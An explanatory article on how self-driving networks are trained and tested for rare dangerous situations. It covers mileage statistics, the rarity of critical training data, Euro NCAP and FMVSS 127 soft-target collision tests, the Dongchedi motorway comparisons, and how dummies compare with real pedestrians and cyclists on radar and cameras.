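# Training and testing self-driving networks on dangerous situations: staged collisions, simulation and the reality gap

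## Why can dangerous situations not simply be collected on the road?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using data from cameras and other sensors. Neural networks now do much of this work. Engineers train a network on a great many recordings of driving, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output is close to what they want. This works well for everyday driving, of which there are plenty of recordings, but much less well for situations like a child running out between parked cars. Recordings contain few such moments, and staging them in real traffic would be unethical. Developers therefore create dangerous situations artificially by driving test cars at soft dummies on closed tracks, building small radio-controlled cars, and running simulations. The usefulness of these substitutes depends on how closely a network's behaviour with them matches its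 behaviour on a real road.

### How the software drives, and how it drifts

Engineers build driving software in two main ways. In the modular design described in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a perception part identifies objects and road structures in the sensor data, other parts estimate the car's position and plan a path, and a control part turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Many systems also have a part that predicts where other road users will go. An end-to-end policy replaces some or all of these parts with a trained network that maps sensor input to a driving plan, or directly to steering and speed commands. The ego vehicle is the car that the software controls. A scenario describes the road, the conditions, the other road users and their movements over time.

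Engineers can test driving software in two ways. In an open-loop test, the software processes a recorded drive, and engineers compare its output with, for example, what the human driver did. If the network steers slightly too far left, the error doesn't affect the next image, which still comes from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the error moves the ego vehicle, so the next image shows the road from the wrong place. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which evaluations on recorded data and evaluations with the system driving gave conflicting results about which inputs cause failures.

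The closed loop exposes a weakness of imitation learning, the training method in which a network copies human drivers. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane and keep their distance, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover after drifting to the edge of the road or getting too close to the car ahead. A small error puts the car in a position slightly outside the examples, where another error is more likely, so errors can build up.

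Errors can compound quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of error as long as the view resembles its training data. If every error stayed isolated, the expected number of bad decisions among the 600 made in a minute would be 0.006. In the worst case, every decision after the first error that minute is also bad. A first error comes on average halfway through, with about 300 decisions still to go, so the expected number rises to 1.8. More generally, an error rate ε over T decisions produces about εT bad decisions if errors stay isolated and up to about εT²/2 if they persist. Real networks recover from many small errors, so their results fall somewhere between these two cases. But a network that has only copied good driving has had little practice at recovering, and more examples of good driving add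 little of that practice.

### How many miles would be enough?

The obvious way to collect dangerous situations is to drive more, until the recordings contain enough of them to learn from and the car has driven far enough for its safety to be judged. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that judgement would require.

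Let F be the probability of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If a car with failure rate F would get through n miles unscathed only 5% of the time, then n clean miles rule out that rate, or any higher one, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F,

because ln(1 − F) is practically equal to −F when F is tiny. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives about 275 million miles without a single death. (The calculation treats each death as a separate event, a simplification, since one crash can kill several people.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

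That figure assumes no deaths. If one occurs, the requirement at the same confidence rises to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that the rate is below a ceiling. The fleet would have to accumulate (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would have to drive even farther to accumulate that many deaths.

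Lesser harms are much easier to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires just under 4 million miles without a reported injury. Road testing can establish how often a car has ordinary crashes, but deadly crashes are too rare to measure easily. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that accurate measurement might have to wait until a great many driverless cars were already on the roads.

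### What 271 million driverless miles have changed

A hundred cars was a generous assumption at the time. Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. That project has since become the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had covered 220.6 million miles with no human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

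So the argument that no developer could ever drive that far is now much weaker, at least for the lower of RAND's two figures. The higher figure, 8.8 billion miles, would still take more than forty years at Waymo's spring pace.

The required miles must also be driven without a death. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas, but its main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the mileage alone does not show that 271 million miles passed without a death. The national average is also a doubtful benchmark. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with it because crash rates vary substantially from place to place.

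A harder problem is that the software keeps changing. Waymo judges readiness separately for each candidate software release, and Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that software changes can require new evidence. A retrained network can lose an ability that its predecessor had, and a total accumulated over years of changing software cannot rule this out for the newest version. Restarting the count at zero after every update would still be too strict, since successive versions presumably share most of their behaviour.

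A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still offer almost no evidence about a particular danger. If a hazard turns up once in 50 million miles, a fleet will meet it about five times in 271 million miles, at different speeds, in different light and quite possibly with different software. Five cases are very few for either training or testing. Some hazards do not turn up at all. The cities in Waymo's figures have no appreciable snowfall, so more miles in Phoenix will not show how the car handles a snow-covered junction.

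### Why rarity also hampers learning

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that large amounts of ordinary driving data make it harder for a network to learn the rare cases.

At each step of training, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the change in the network's weights that would improve the result, and applies the average. This average is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the network should change. Suppose the aim is to avoid crashes and one moment in a million is safety-critical. With batches of 1,000 moments, only about one batch in a thousand contains a critical moment. In the other 999, the examples change the weights in various directions unrelated to avoiding crashes. These changes cancel out over a very long run but not within a single batch, where they leave noise.

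Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that counts only the critical moments and sets the contribution of all other moments to zero. Both are right on average. If ρ is the share of critical moments, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the filtered one, so it is at least a million times as large when one moment in a million is critical. They describe this growth as exponential in rarity because they define rarity as the number of zeros in 1/ρ, but the variance grows only in proportion to 1/ρ itself.

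The result assumes that ordinary moments contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the moment is critical. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold approximately at the start of training, when the weights are still random, and they say that neither has to hold strictly in practice. The exact factor is therefore less reliable than the direction of the effect.

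Filtering helps less than the factor of a million suggests, because it removes noise but adds no new dangerous moments. Under the same assumptions, and with the average lesson of a critical moment held fixed, the number of examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/ρ² without filtering and as 1/ρ with it. Filtering therefore saves an enormous number of examples, but a developer must still wait for rare events to happen.

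It is also hard to say which moments to keep. In an earlier version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) note that crashes alone are not enough, because the network has to learn from the difference between crashes and near misses. Even in a recording of a crash, everything before the other driver's dangerous manoeuvre may be ordinary driving that is no use for learning about crashes. A similar problem arises in perception, where misreading an object in one image may be harmless, but misreading it in several images in a row is dangerous and far rarer. According to the published version of the paper, ordinary data often outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for rebalancing data usually cope with less than a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical moments to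 learn from.

Liu and Feng themselves raise a decent objection to the need for dangerous training data. People typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and hardly any of them have to crash first. They bring a general understanding of the world to the task, and a network with enough of the same understanding might need few or no dangerous examples in training. It would still have to be tested on dangerous situations to find out whether it copes.

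### What road testing costs the people in the car

Testing on public roads exposes other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find. It has also injured test drivers. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025, based on US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* gives a looser "upwards of 20". BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* cites reports of 11 injuries in 2025 from Transdev, a firm that employs test drivers for Waymo.

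Many of these people were hurt without any collision, when the car braked or swerved hard. According to Richman, one Waymo braked so sharply for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. In another car, the steering wheel turned by itself and caught the driver's hand. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something on the road. A false detection can therefore hurt someone even when the road ahead is empty. These reports don't include the hours driven, so they cannot be used to calculate an injury rate or to tell whether the job is more dangerous than other driving work.

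### The substitutes and the reality gap

On a closed track, developers can stage a near-collision with a dummy and repeat it. They can also stage physical crashes with small cars at little cost. Simulation makes a rare situation repeatable and cheaper to test, and many copies can run in parallel. Developers can also combine simulation with real hardware in several ways.

In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs with a fully simulated vehicle and world. Waymo has published an example in which its software avoids a car coming the wrong way. The sequence starts with a recording of a real event, then switches to camera and lidar images that a generative network produces as the drive continues (lidar measures distance with laser light).

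In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical vehicle moves while its sensor input is simulated. For example, a car might drive across an empty airfield while its computer receives images of a busy junction. When a simulated van pulls out, the car's real brakes engage, and the simulator uses the measured deceleration to generate the next image. This tests the car with its actual tyres, brakes and delays, without the risk of hitting a real van.

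Mixed reality inserts simulated objects into live data from the car's real sensors. The cameras record the real track with its light and shadows, and software draws a pedestrian into each image before the network receives it. Research groups use the term differently, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such labels do not specify which parts of a test are real. They list six parts separately: the road and its conditions, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's position, the car's physical response, and the computer with its driving software.

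Results obtained with a stand-in for the real thing can differ from the corresponding real results, and this difference is called a reality gap. Simulated images may lack the glare or dirt of real ones, which is a perception gap. A simulated car may stop in a shorter distance than the real car does on wet asphalt, which is an actuation gap. The resulting difference in how the car drives is the behaviour gap.

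The gap between simulation and reality can mislead testers in two ways. If the simulated road is easier than the real one, the car can pass a test that it would fail in reality, which gives the developer false confidence. The car can also fail a test that it would pass in reality, because a flaw in the simulation disrupts the network. Engineers then try to repair a fault that exists only in the simulator. They can discover this mistake by trying to reproduce the failure with a real car, but they have no particular reason to recheck a test that the car wrongly passed.

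A small gap between simulation and reality in one respect does not guarantee a small gap in another. Simulated images that look convincing to a person can still change what a network does, while a visible flaw may not affect the driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, for instance of both the sensor data and the driving or safety outcome. Most of the research therefore cannot link a discrepancy in the images or the physics to a wrong test result.

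## How is a collision staged with dummies, inflatable cars and remote-controlled targets?

To stage a collision, testers put a soft target where the other road user would be, move it along a precisely timed path and let the car approach at normal speed. If the car fails to brake, it knocks over a dummy. The crew then puts the dummy back together and repeats the run.

### Soft targets and what carries them

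A soft target has to look real to cameras, radar and lidar, yet give way without damaging the car. Pedestrian dummies have light, padded bodies and jointed legs that motors swing to imitate walking. Cyclist and motorcyclist dummies sit on equally light imitation bikes.

The first widely used car targets were inflatable copies of the back of a small car, which another vehicle towed along the track. They were good enough for rear-end collisions but looked wrong from the side or the front. Test laboratories have largely replaced them with the Global Vehicle Target, a full car shape made of soft panels under a printed cover. Hook-and-loop fasteners hold the panels together, so the target falls apart when a car hits it, and the crew can rebuild it in minutes. Because it resembles a car from every side, testers can also use it at junctions and in head-on scenarios.

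Pedestrian and cyclist dummies often stand on a thin plate that a motor pulls across the track with a belt. The dummy can move only in a straight line, and the length of the belt limits its run-up. A self-propelled platform has neither limit. It is a flat robot, roughly ten centimetres high, with sloping edges that let a car drive over it after hitting the target on top.

A remote-controlled platform follows a programmed path during a run, using satellite positioning with corrections from a fixed reference station. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody steers the platform by radio during the run. The radio link carries the start signal, timing data and the emergency stop. An operator may steer the platform by hand back to its starting point, but few people could repeat a manoeuvre by joystick to within a tenth of a second. Steering by hand over radio is more common with small model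 cars.

### One run, from preparation to reset

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has one of the most detailed public procedures for staging collisions. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) covers tests of emergency braking and collision warnings, but the steps for testing a driverless car are much the same.

Testers first choose a scenario, the speeds and the intended impact point, which they express as a percentage of the car's width, with 0% at the edge nearest the kerb and 50% in the middle. A pedestrian walking out from the kerb would be a quarter of the way across the car's path at a 25% impact and three quarters of the way across at 75%.

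Testers then prepare the car and the track. The surface must be dry and grippy. Daytime runs need more than 2,000 lux of even light without strong shadows, and the car must not drive toward or directly away from the sun. The area near the path must be clear of stray objects, and nothing in the background can have an outline like the target's. The manufacturer can ask the laboratory to drive the car for up to 100 km beforehand to calibrate its sensors.

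Testers then synchronise the two paths so that the car would hit the target at the chosen point if it did not react. They record the car and the target at least 100 times a second, with positions accurate to 3 cm, and align the recordings using satellite time stamps. Robots usually hold the car's speed and steering steady during the approach. When the dummy is a pedestrian crossing the road, the car may exceed its planned speed by up to 1 km/h but not fall below it, and it must stay within 5 cm of its line. The dummy's speed may vary by only 0.2 km/h. If either strays outside these limits before the car's safety system reacts, the run is invalid.

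By default, the formal test starts four seconds before the car and target would collide if both kept their speed and course (a time to collision of four seconds). Turning, braking and crossing scenarios have their own starting points. A pedestrian crossing test, for example, starts half a second after the dummy has finished accelerating. Once a test has started, nobody touches the brake, and the driver or robot releases the accelerator when the car has slowed by 5 km/h, so that pressing the accelerator doesn't override the automatic braking. A crossing run ends when the car stops or hits the target, or when one of them leaves the other's path.

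The laboratory judges the result from the recorded positions. It draws a line around the front of the car and an imaginary box around the target, and the car's speed when the two meet counts as the impact speed. To find when braking began, testers look for the first moment when deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then go back to where it passed 1 m/s². The crew then resets the target for the next run.

A driverless car makes the timing harder to set because it controls its own approach. It may slow down when it sees a row of parked cars and arrive a second late, and in that second a child dummy moving at 5 km/h travels another 1.4 m. To test emergency reactions, the testers can make the target adjust its timing to the approaching car, which guarantees a dangerous encounter but removes the benefit of the car's caution. To test driving as a whole, they can leave the timing alone and count the early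 slowing as a success. A pass rate therefore means little unless the developer explains which method it used.

### A child steps out from behind a parked car

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, and passes 1 m from a row of parked cars. A child dummy will cross at 5 km/h, or 1.39 m/s, and should meet the middle of the car. Euro NCAP uses these speeds, but the distances are invented.

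The meeting point is 1.9 m beyond the line of parked cars, which is the 1 m gap plus half the car's width. If the dummy starts 3 m behind that line and reaches full speed over the first metre, it accelerates for 1.44 seconds and covers the remaining 3.9 m in 2.81 seconds, a total of 4.25 seconds. The carrier must therefore start when the front of the car is about 71 m away.

| Event | Time before planned impact | Car's distance from meeting point | Dummy's distance from meeting point |
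|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy starts moving | 4.25 s | 70.8 m | 4.9 m |
| Dummy reaches 5 km/h | 2.81 s | 46.8 m | 3.9 m |
| Formal test starts | 2.31 s | 38.5 m | 3.2 m |
| Dummy passes the line of parked cars | 1.37 s | 22.8 m | 1.9 m |
| Planned impact, without braking | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |

The time to collision is 1.37 seconds when the child dummy comes into view (ignoring that a camera may see it slightly earlier, past the corner of the last parked car). If the car needs 0.4 seconds to detect the dummy and build up brake pressure, it travels 6.7 m before slowing down. Braking at 9 m/s² then takes another 15.4 m, so the car stops 0.7 m short of the dummy.

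With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car hits the dummy at about 15 km/h. Because the dummy has kept walking, the contact is near the far edge of the car, at about 90% of its width, instead of in the middle. At 40 km/h, the same delay would still leave almost 3 m to spare. Close to the car's limit, a tenth of a second can decide the result, so the timing must be exact. Launching the dummy a tenth of a second late would shift the planned impact point by 14 cm, or 8% of the car's width.

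### How Euro NCAP scores the runs

Each scenario is a grid of car speeds combined with impact points or target speeds. The main ones cover these ranges:

| Scenario | Car's speed | Target's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80 km/h | 0 |
| Car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², one second in front | 30–130 km/h | same as the car |
| Adult walks out from the near side | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Adult runs out from the far side | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h |
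| Child emerges from behind parked cars | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Cyclist crosses | 10–60 km/h | 10–20 km/h |
| Car turns across an oncoming car | 10–25 km/h | 30–80 km/h |
| Another car crosses at a junction | 20–80 km/h | 20–80 km/h, not in every combination |

In the rear-end and straight-crossing pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, a car can earn some points by slowing down before it hits the target. If it approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h, avoiding contact earns full marks, an impact at up to 10 km/h earns 75%, up to 20 km/h 50%, up to 30 km/h 25%, and anything faster nothing. The 15 km/h impact in the example above would earn half marks. When a car turns across traffic or meets another vehicle at a junction, any contact scores zero. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP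 Consumer Rating Scheme*.

The manufacturer predicts the result for every cell in the grid, either from simulation or simply by stating it. The laboratory tests only the cells Euro NCAP picks, which are three to five per scenario chosen at random from the standard range, plus two from an extended range. If only one of three standard runs matches the prediction, a manufacturer that simulated its results keeps a third of the points, while one that only stated them loses them all. Simulation therefore already contributes directly to the ratings, and the track runs serve as a spot check.

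Euro NCAP also varies the standard runs to discourage systems that work only under standard conditions. A child dummy might move up to 3 km/h faster or start closer to the road, or a human might steer instead of the robot. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also covers clutter, different obstructions and headlight glare. The laboratory runs no verification tests for rain, fog, low sun or targets of unusual appearance, and manufacturers supply evidence from real driving instead. A good track score is therefore weak evidence of how a network handles a pedestrian in unusual clothes on a wet evening.

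Euro NCAP excludes all head-on scenarios from its regular track programme, as well as turning and crossing scenarios in which the target exceeds 60 km/h. Even with soft targets, these tests could injure people or damage equipment, and the target platforms have physical limits. Manufacturers that claim good performance in these scenarios must support the claim with simulations or data from their own tracks.

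### The American rule and its uncertain date

The American standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), is a legal requirement for selling a car rather than a rating. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024 for cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

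The 90 mph requirement is only that the brakes come on, not that the car stops in time. For the 62 mph requirement, automatic braking has to prevent contact by itself only up to 80 km/h (50 mph). In faster test runs, the driver or a robot also presses the brake, but not hard enough to avoid the crash alone. A car fails if it makes any contact, however gentle. NHTSA revised the rule in November 2024 and, among other changes, corrected an error in the scenario with a hidden pedestrian (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

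Large manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline still applies because the agency has only opened a 60-day consultation, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final.

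NHTSA justified the delay partly with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Its announcement contains no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how far the cars fell short. The manufacturers' association sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, which it calls practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes their complaint that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

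Manufacturers also warn that cars built to meet the rule will brake erratically. This is a fair concern about any test made up only of staged collisions, since a car that brakes for everything would pass. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) includes complaints from truck drivers whose vehicles braked for the shadow of a bridge or for guardrails on a bend. FMVSS 127 therefore includes runs in which the car must not brake hard, such as driving over a steel plate or between two parked cars. If a car brakes very strongly, Euro NCAP can require its manufacturer to show that false alarms are rare, and may check this with harmless scenarios of its own. Both safeguards cover far fewer harmless things than a car meets on a real road.

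### How driverless-car developers use closed courses

In its 2017 safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, Waymo described a 91-acre mock city in California with high-speed roads, suburban driveways and a railway crossing. Its staff used the site to stage rare situations and to check new software before releasing it to cars on public roads. Unlike Euro NCAP's laboratories, Waymo can invent the scenario, choose the timing, repeat a run as often as it likes and decide what counts as a pass.

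Waymo's staged runs are part of a larger programme, which Kusano and colleagues describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). They tested how the software responds when another road user causes a conflict that calls for urgent evasive action. They drew the scenarios from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. They compared the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the conflict, a stricter standard than the average driver.

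The scored tests in this programme all took place in simulation, though Waymo built some of the simulations from sensor data recorded on a test track. The company can stage a dangerous cut-in once with real cars, then test each new software version in a simulation of it. This saves much track time and partly addresses the problem that results for one version may not hold for the next. But if the new software brakes earlier than the car did on the track, the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would detect, and the simulator has to fill in the difference. The result then depends on the quality of the simulation as well as the staged run. Waymo also chose the scenarios and built the benchmark, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

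### The Dongchedi motorway tests

Public comparisons between manufacturers are unusual, and the best-known recent one comes from China. In July 2025 the car website Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, published tests of 36 models on a closed section of motorway. The cars' driver-assistance systems could steer and brake but still required human supervision.

The testers staged six dangerous situations. In one, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. Others involved roadworks, an accident scene at night and an animal running across the road. Each of the 36 cars attempted each situation once, making 216 runs. No car passed all six. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X did best, with five passes each. Many cars struck targets that an attentive driver would probably have avoided.

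Some manufacturers objected. Huawei's car alliance, whose models had done worse than Tesla's, refused to comment on what it called a "so-called test". Critics argued that the surrounding cars had not kept the same speeds and distances in every run, so some models faced a harder version. Such differences matter because a tenth of a second can decide whether a car near its limit passes or fails, as the example with the child showed. Moving traffic on a motorway is also much harder to synchronise than one dummy on a belt.

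Even if every car had faced identical conditions, one attempt per situation would be too few to rank the cars reliably. A car with an even chance of passing each situation would pass at least five out of six about 11% of the time (7 in 64), so in a group of 36 such cars, about four would be expected to match Tesla's score by luck. The real cars were not all equally good, and Tesla had two models at the top, which is slightly stronger evidence than one. Chance and small differences in timing are less likely to explain the poor results across the whole field. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that driver-assistance systems on sale in 2025 could not be trusted with sudden hazards at motorway speed, but weak evidence about which manufacturer's system was best.

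### Staged recordings as training data

The runs described so far test an existing system. A developer could also use the recordings to train a network, for instance by adding a hundred near-collisions with dummies to its ordinary driving data. This is attractive because near-collisions are rare on the road. Waymo's 2017 report mentioned giving its cars experience of unusual situations on the closed course, which could include training.

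There is very little public evidence that training on staged recordings helps a network handle real hazards. A convincing experiment would train the same network twice, with and without the recordings, and compare the versions on real hazards that neither had seen. Developers may well have done this internally, but they have not published a well-known comparison of this kind. A good result on the test track can't replace that comparison, because the network may only have learned to recognise the track.

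The amount of data is also small. Euro NCAP's grid for the hidden child has six car speeds, three impact points and two lighting conditions, which makes 36 runs. In the example above, each run lasts 2.3 seconds from the formal start to the planned impact, so all 36 would produce less than a minute and a half of critical driving. A developer can record many more runs, but most would show the same few dummies crossing the same tarmac. The tidy conditions that make a test fair are a drawback for training, because a network could learn to brake for a lone upright figure on an empty track.

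Using the same kind of staging for training and testing would also weaken the test. Euro NCAP's random selection makes it harder to prepare for individual cells, but the scenarios and target specifications are public. A network trained on dummies built to those specifications could pass every run without getting any better at recognising real children. A developer that trains on staged runs therefore needs to reserve some targets, locations and movements for testing.

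## Does a network respond to a dummy as it would to a person?

A car that brakes for a dummy may not brake for a person. Whether it does depends on how similar the two are in the sensor data and on which features the network uses to recognise people. Those features may not be the ones a human would notice.

A network that would stop for a real child may fail to stop for a dummy because the dummy moves stiffly or has an odd radar echo, so the failed run wrongly suggests that the network is unsafe. A network may also recognise the standard dummy but miss people who look different, and passing the test then gives false confidence.

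Training on the dummies makes false confidence more likely, and at least one development team has done it. In *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency* (2024), researchers started with 2.2 million real scenes and added about 50,000 containing computer-generated copies of Euro NCAP's child, adult, bicycle and motorbike dummies. They described detecting these dummies as the key perception task for the Euro NCAP rating. The real scenes contained 6.3 million people, so the network also had many chances to learn what real people look like.

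### What looks real to a camera, a lidar and a radar

A network that processes camera images can use outline, colour, texture and the movement of arms and legs between images. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape and how much laser light each point returns. Most car lidars use near-infrared light, which some black fabrics reflect strongly, so a dummy's clothes can look realistic to a person but return a different amount of laser light than real clothes would.

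Engineers describe the strength of a radar echo by its radar cross-section, the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. They give it in square metres or in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. People have a much smaller radar cross-section than other road targets, according to *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (2019), and their swinging limbs give the echo a distinctive pattern.

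This pattern comes from the Doppler effect. An object approaching a radar at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 mm for a 77 GHz car radar. If a person walks toward a stationary radar at 5 km/h, the torso shifts the echo by about 710 Hz. The foot on the ground causes no shift, and the swinging foot causes a larger shift than the torso because it moves faster. Only motion along the line between the radar and the person shifts the frequency, so the pattern is much weaker when someone crosses the road at a right angle.

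Euro NCAP's adult dummy is made of material that imitates how an average person reflects radar, according to the *COST INTERACT Whitepaper on Signal Processing for Communications* (2024). Its movement is less realistic, because its motors move only the legs. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe an adult dummy whose arms stay where the tester puts them and a child dummy whose arms are fixed. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) cites dummies' unrealistic movement as one reason to use simulation instead.

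### What ISO 19206 covers and omits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements for soft targets in the ISO 19206 series. The pedestrian part, ISO (2018), covers size, shape, clothing, radar cross-section and the Doppler effect. It describes an adult and a seven-year-old child, and ISO (2025) has since added infants and toddlers. The cyclist part, ISO (2020), includes the Doppler effect of turning wheels and pedalling legs.

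Before there was a standard, researchers tried several pedestrian dummies with 16 vehicles that had different kinds of sensors. *Evaluation of pedestrian targets for use in AEB testing* reports that all the vehicles detected the dummies that met a draft specification best. That was a subjective judgement, and the draft did not yet fully cover radar. A dummy could also be easier to detect than a person, so easy detection does not show that a dummy is realistic.

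The pedestrian part advises laboratories to measure real people and use the results to set limits for the dummy's radar cross-section, separately for each radar model and frequency. Rossman and colleagues point out that it contains only an example graph for one unnamed radar, without the formula behind it, and sets no minimum share of measurements that must fall within the limits. In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*, Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) found that the cyclist part also lacks a minimum share, so they used the 92% threshold set for cars and motorcycles. ISO (2018) has been due for revision since October 2024.

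### How soft targets compare on radar

NHTSA has measured soft targets with a robotic cart carrying two car radars. In *Passenger Vehicle Surrogate Test Target Radar Return Repeatability* (Zeits, Nagy and colleagues, 2025), the cart approached a soft car and nine real vehicles from behind, from 100 m down to 5 m, then circled each one at 30 m. The researchers checked how much of the approach fell within ISO's limits for echo strength. They also calculated what share of the echo came from places where a small car should reflect little, a share that ISO limits to 4%.

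| Vehicle | Approach within ISO's limits | Echo from unexpected places |
|---|---|---|
| Soft car, 15 sessions | 85–100% | 1–8% |
| Hatchback | 100% | 3–4% |
| Crossover | 100% | 6–8% |
| Saloon | 100% | 24–28% |
| Pickup | 100% | 34–41% |
| Minivan | 96–100% | 40–42% |
| School bus | 39–51% | 76–85% |

The soft car is therefore a good radar substitute for a small hatchback but a poor one for a school bus. For the vehicles in between, the echo has about the right strength but comes from different places, which Zeits and colleagues attribute to body shape and wheelbase. The permitted range of echo strength is also wide. From the side at 30 m, it runs from 13 to 30 decibels, or about 20 to 1,000 square metres, so one compliant target can reflect fifty times as much as another. Wear seems to matter less. In NHTSA's *Vehicle test device radar return characteristics*, 50 impacts at 20 km/h left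 the echo of each soft car mostly unchanged.

Pedestrian dummies were less consistent. Rossman and colleagues measured the radar echoes of an adult and a child dummy from 40 m to 4 m at four angles. They did this in ten sessions and took the dummies apart between sessions. With radars at three heights, the adult dummy's echo always stayed within the example limits when the dummy stood side-on, as it does when crossing in front of a car. When it faced the radar, the share within the limits fell as low as 35%. In an earlier series with the radars at a single height, the share for the same view ranged from 7% to 100%. Metal calibration targets gave steady readings throughout, so the variation came from the dummies.

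The child dummy's echo also varied when measured from the side, with between 57% and 100% of it within the limits. In the test where a child walks out from behind parked cars, a laboratory could therefore repeat the timing perfectly and still get a slightly different radar echo. Rossman and colleagues measured no real people, and the dummies' legs were still, so the results show how consistent a dummy's echo is but not how closely it resembles a person's.

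### The same car and two makes of dummy

Radar measurements cannot show whether such differences change what a car does. Forkenbrock and colleagues tested this more directly by driving four cars toward the backs of bicycle and motorcycle dummies from two manufacturers, 4activeSystems and AB Dynamics, which both say their dummies meet the ISO requirements.

A Tesla Model 3 avoided a stationary AB Dynamics bicycle in the middle of its path in every run from 10 to 40 km/h, but it hit the 4activeSystems bicycle in two of three runs at 20 km/h. At 10 km/h, with the bicycles nearer the edge of its path, the car instead hit the AB Dynamics bicycle in two of three runs and avoided the 4activeSystems bicycle in both runs. Radar cannot explain these differences because this Tesla's forward sensors are cameras.

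Forkenbrock and colleagues had a Toyota Corolla follow a motorcycle dummy at 50 km/h, 40 m behind, until the motorcycle braked. The car avoided the 4activeSystems dummy in all 20 runs but hit the AB Dynamics dummy in 5 of 16, at 47 to 50 km/h, having barely slowed. If the make did not matter, all five collisions would involve the AB Dynamics dummy only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this comparison was among the most striking of dozens. Neither make was consistently harder to avoid, and the researchers could not explain the differences. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a dummy meeting the standard will produce the same reaction as a person.

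### Dummies in reflective clothing

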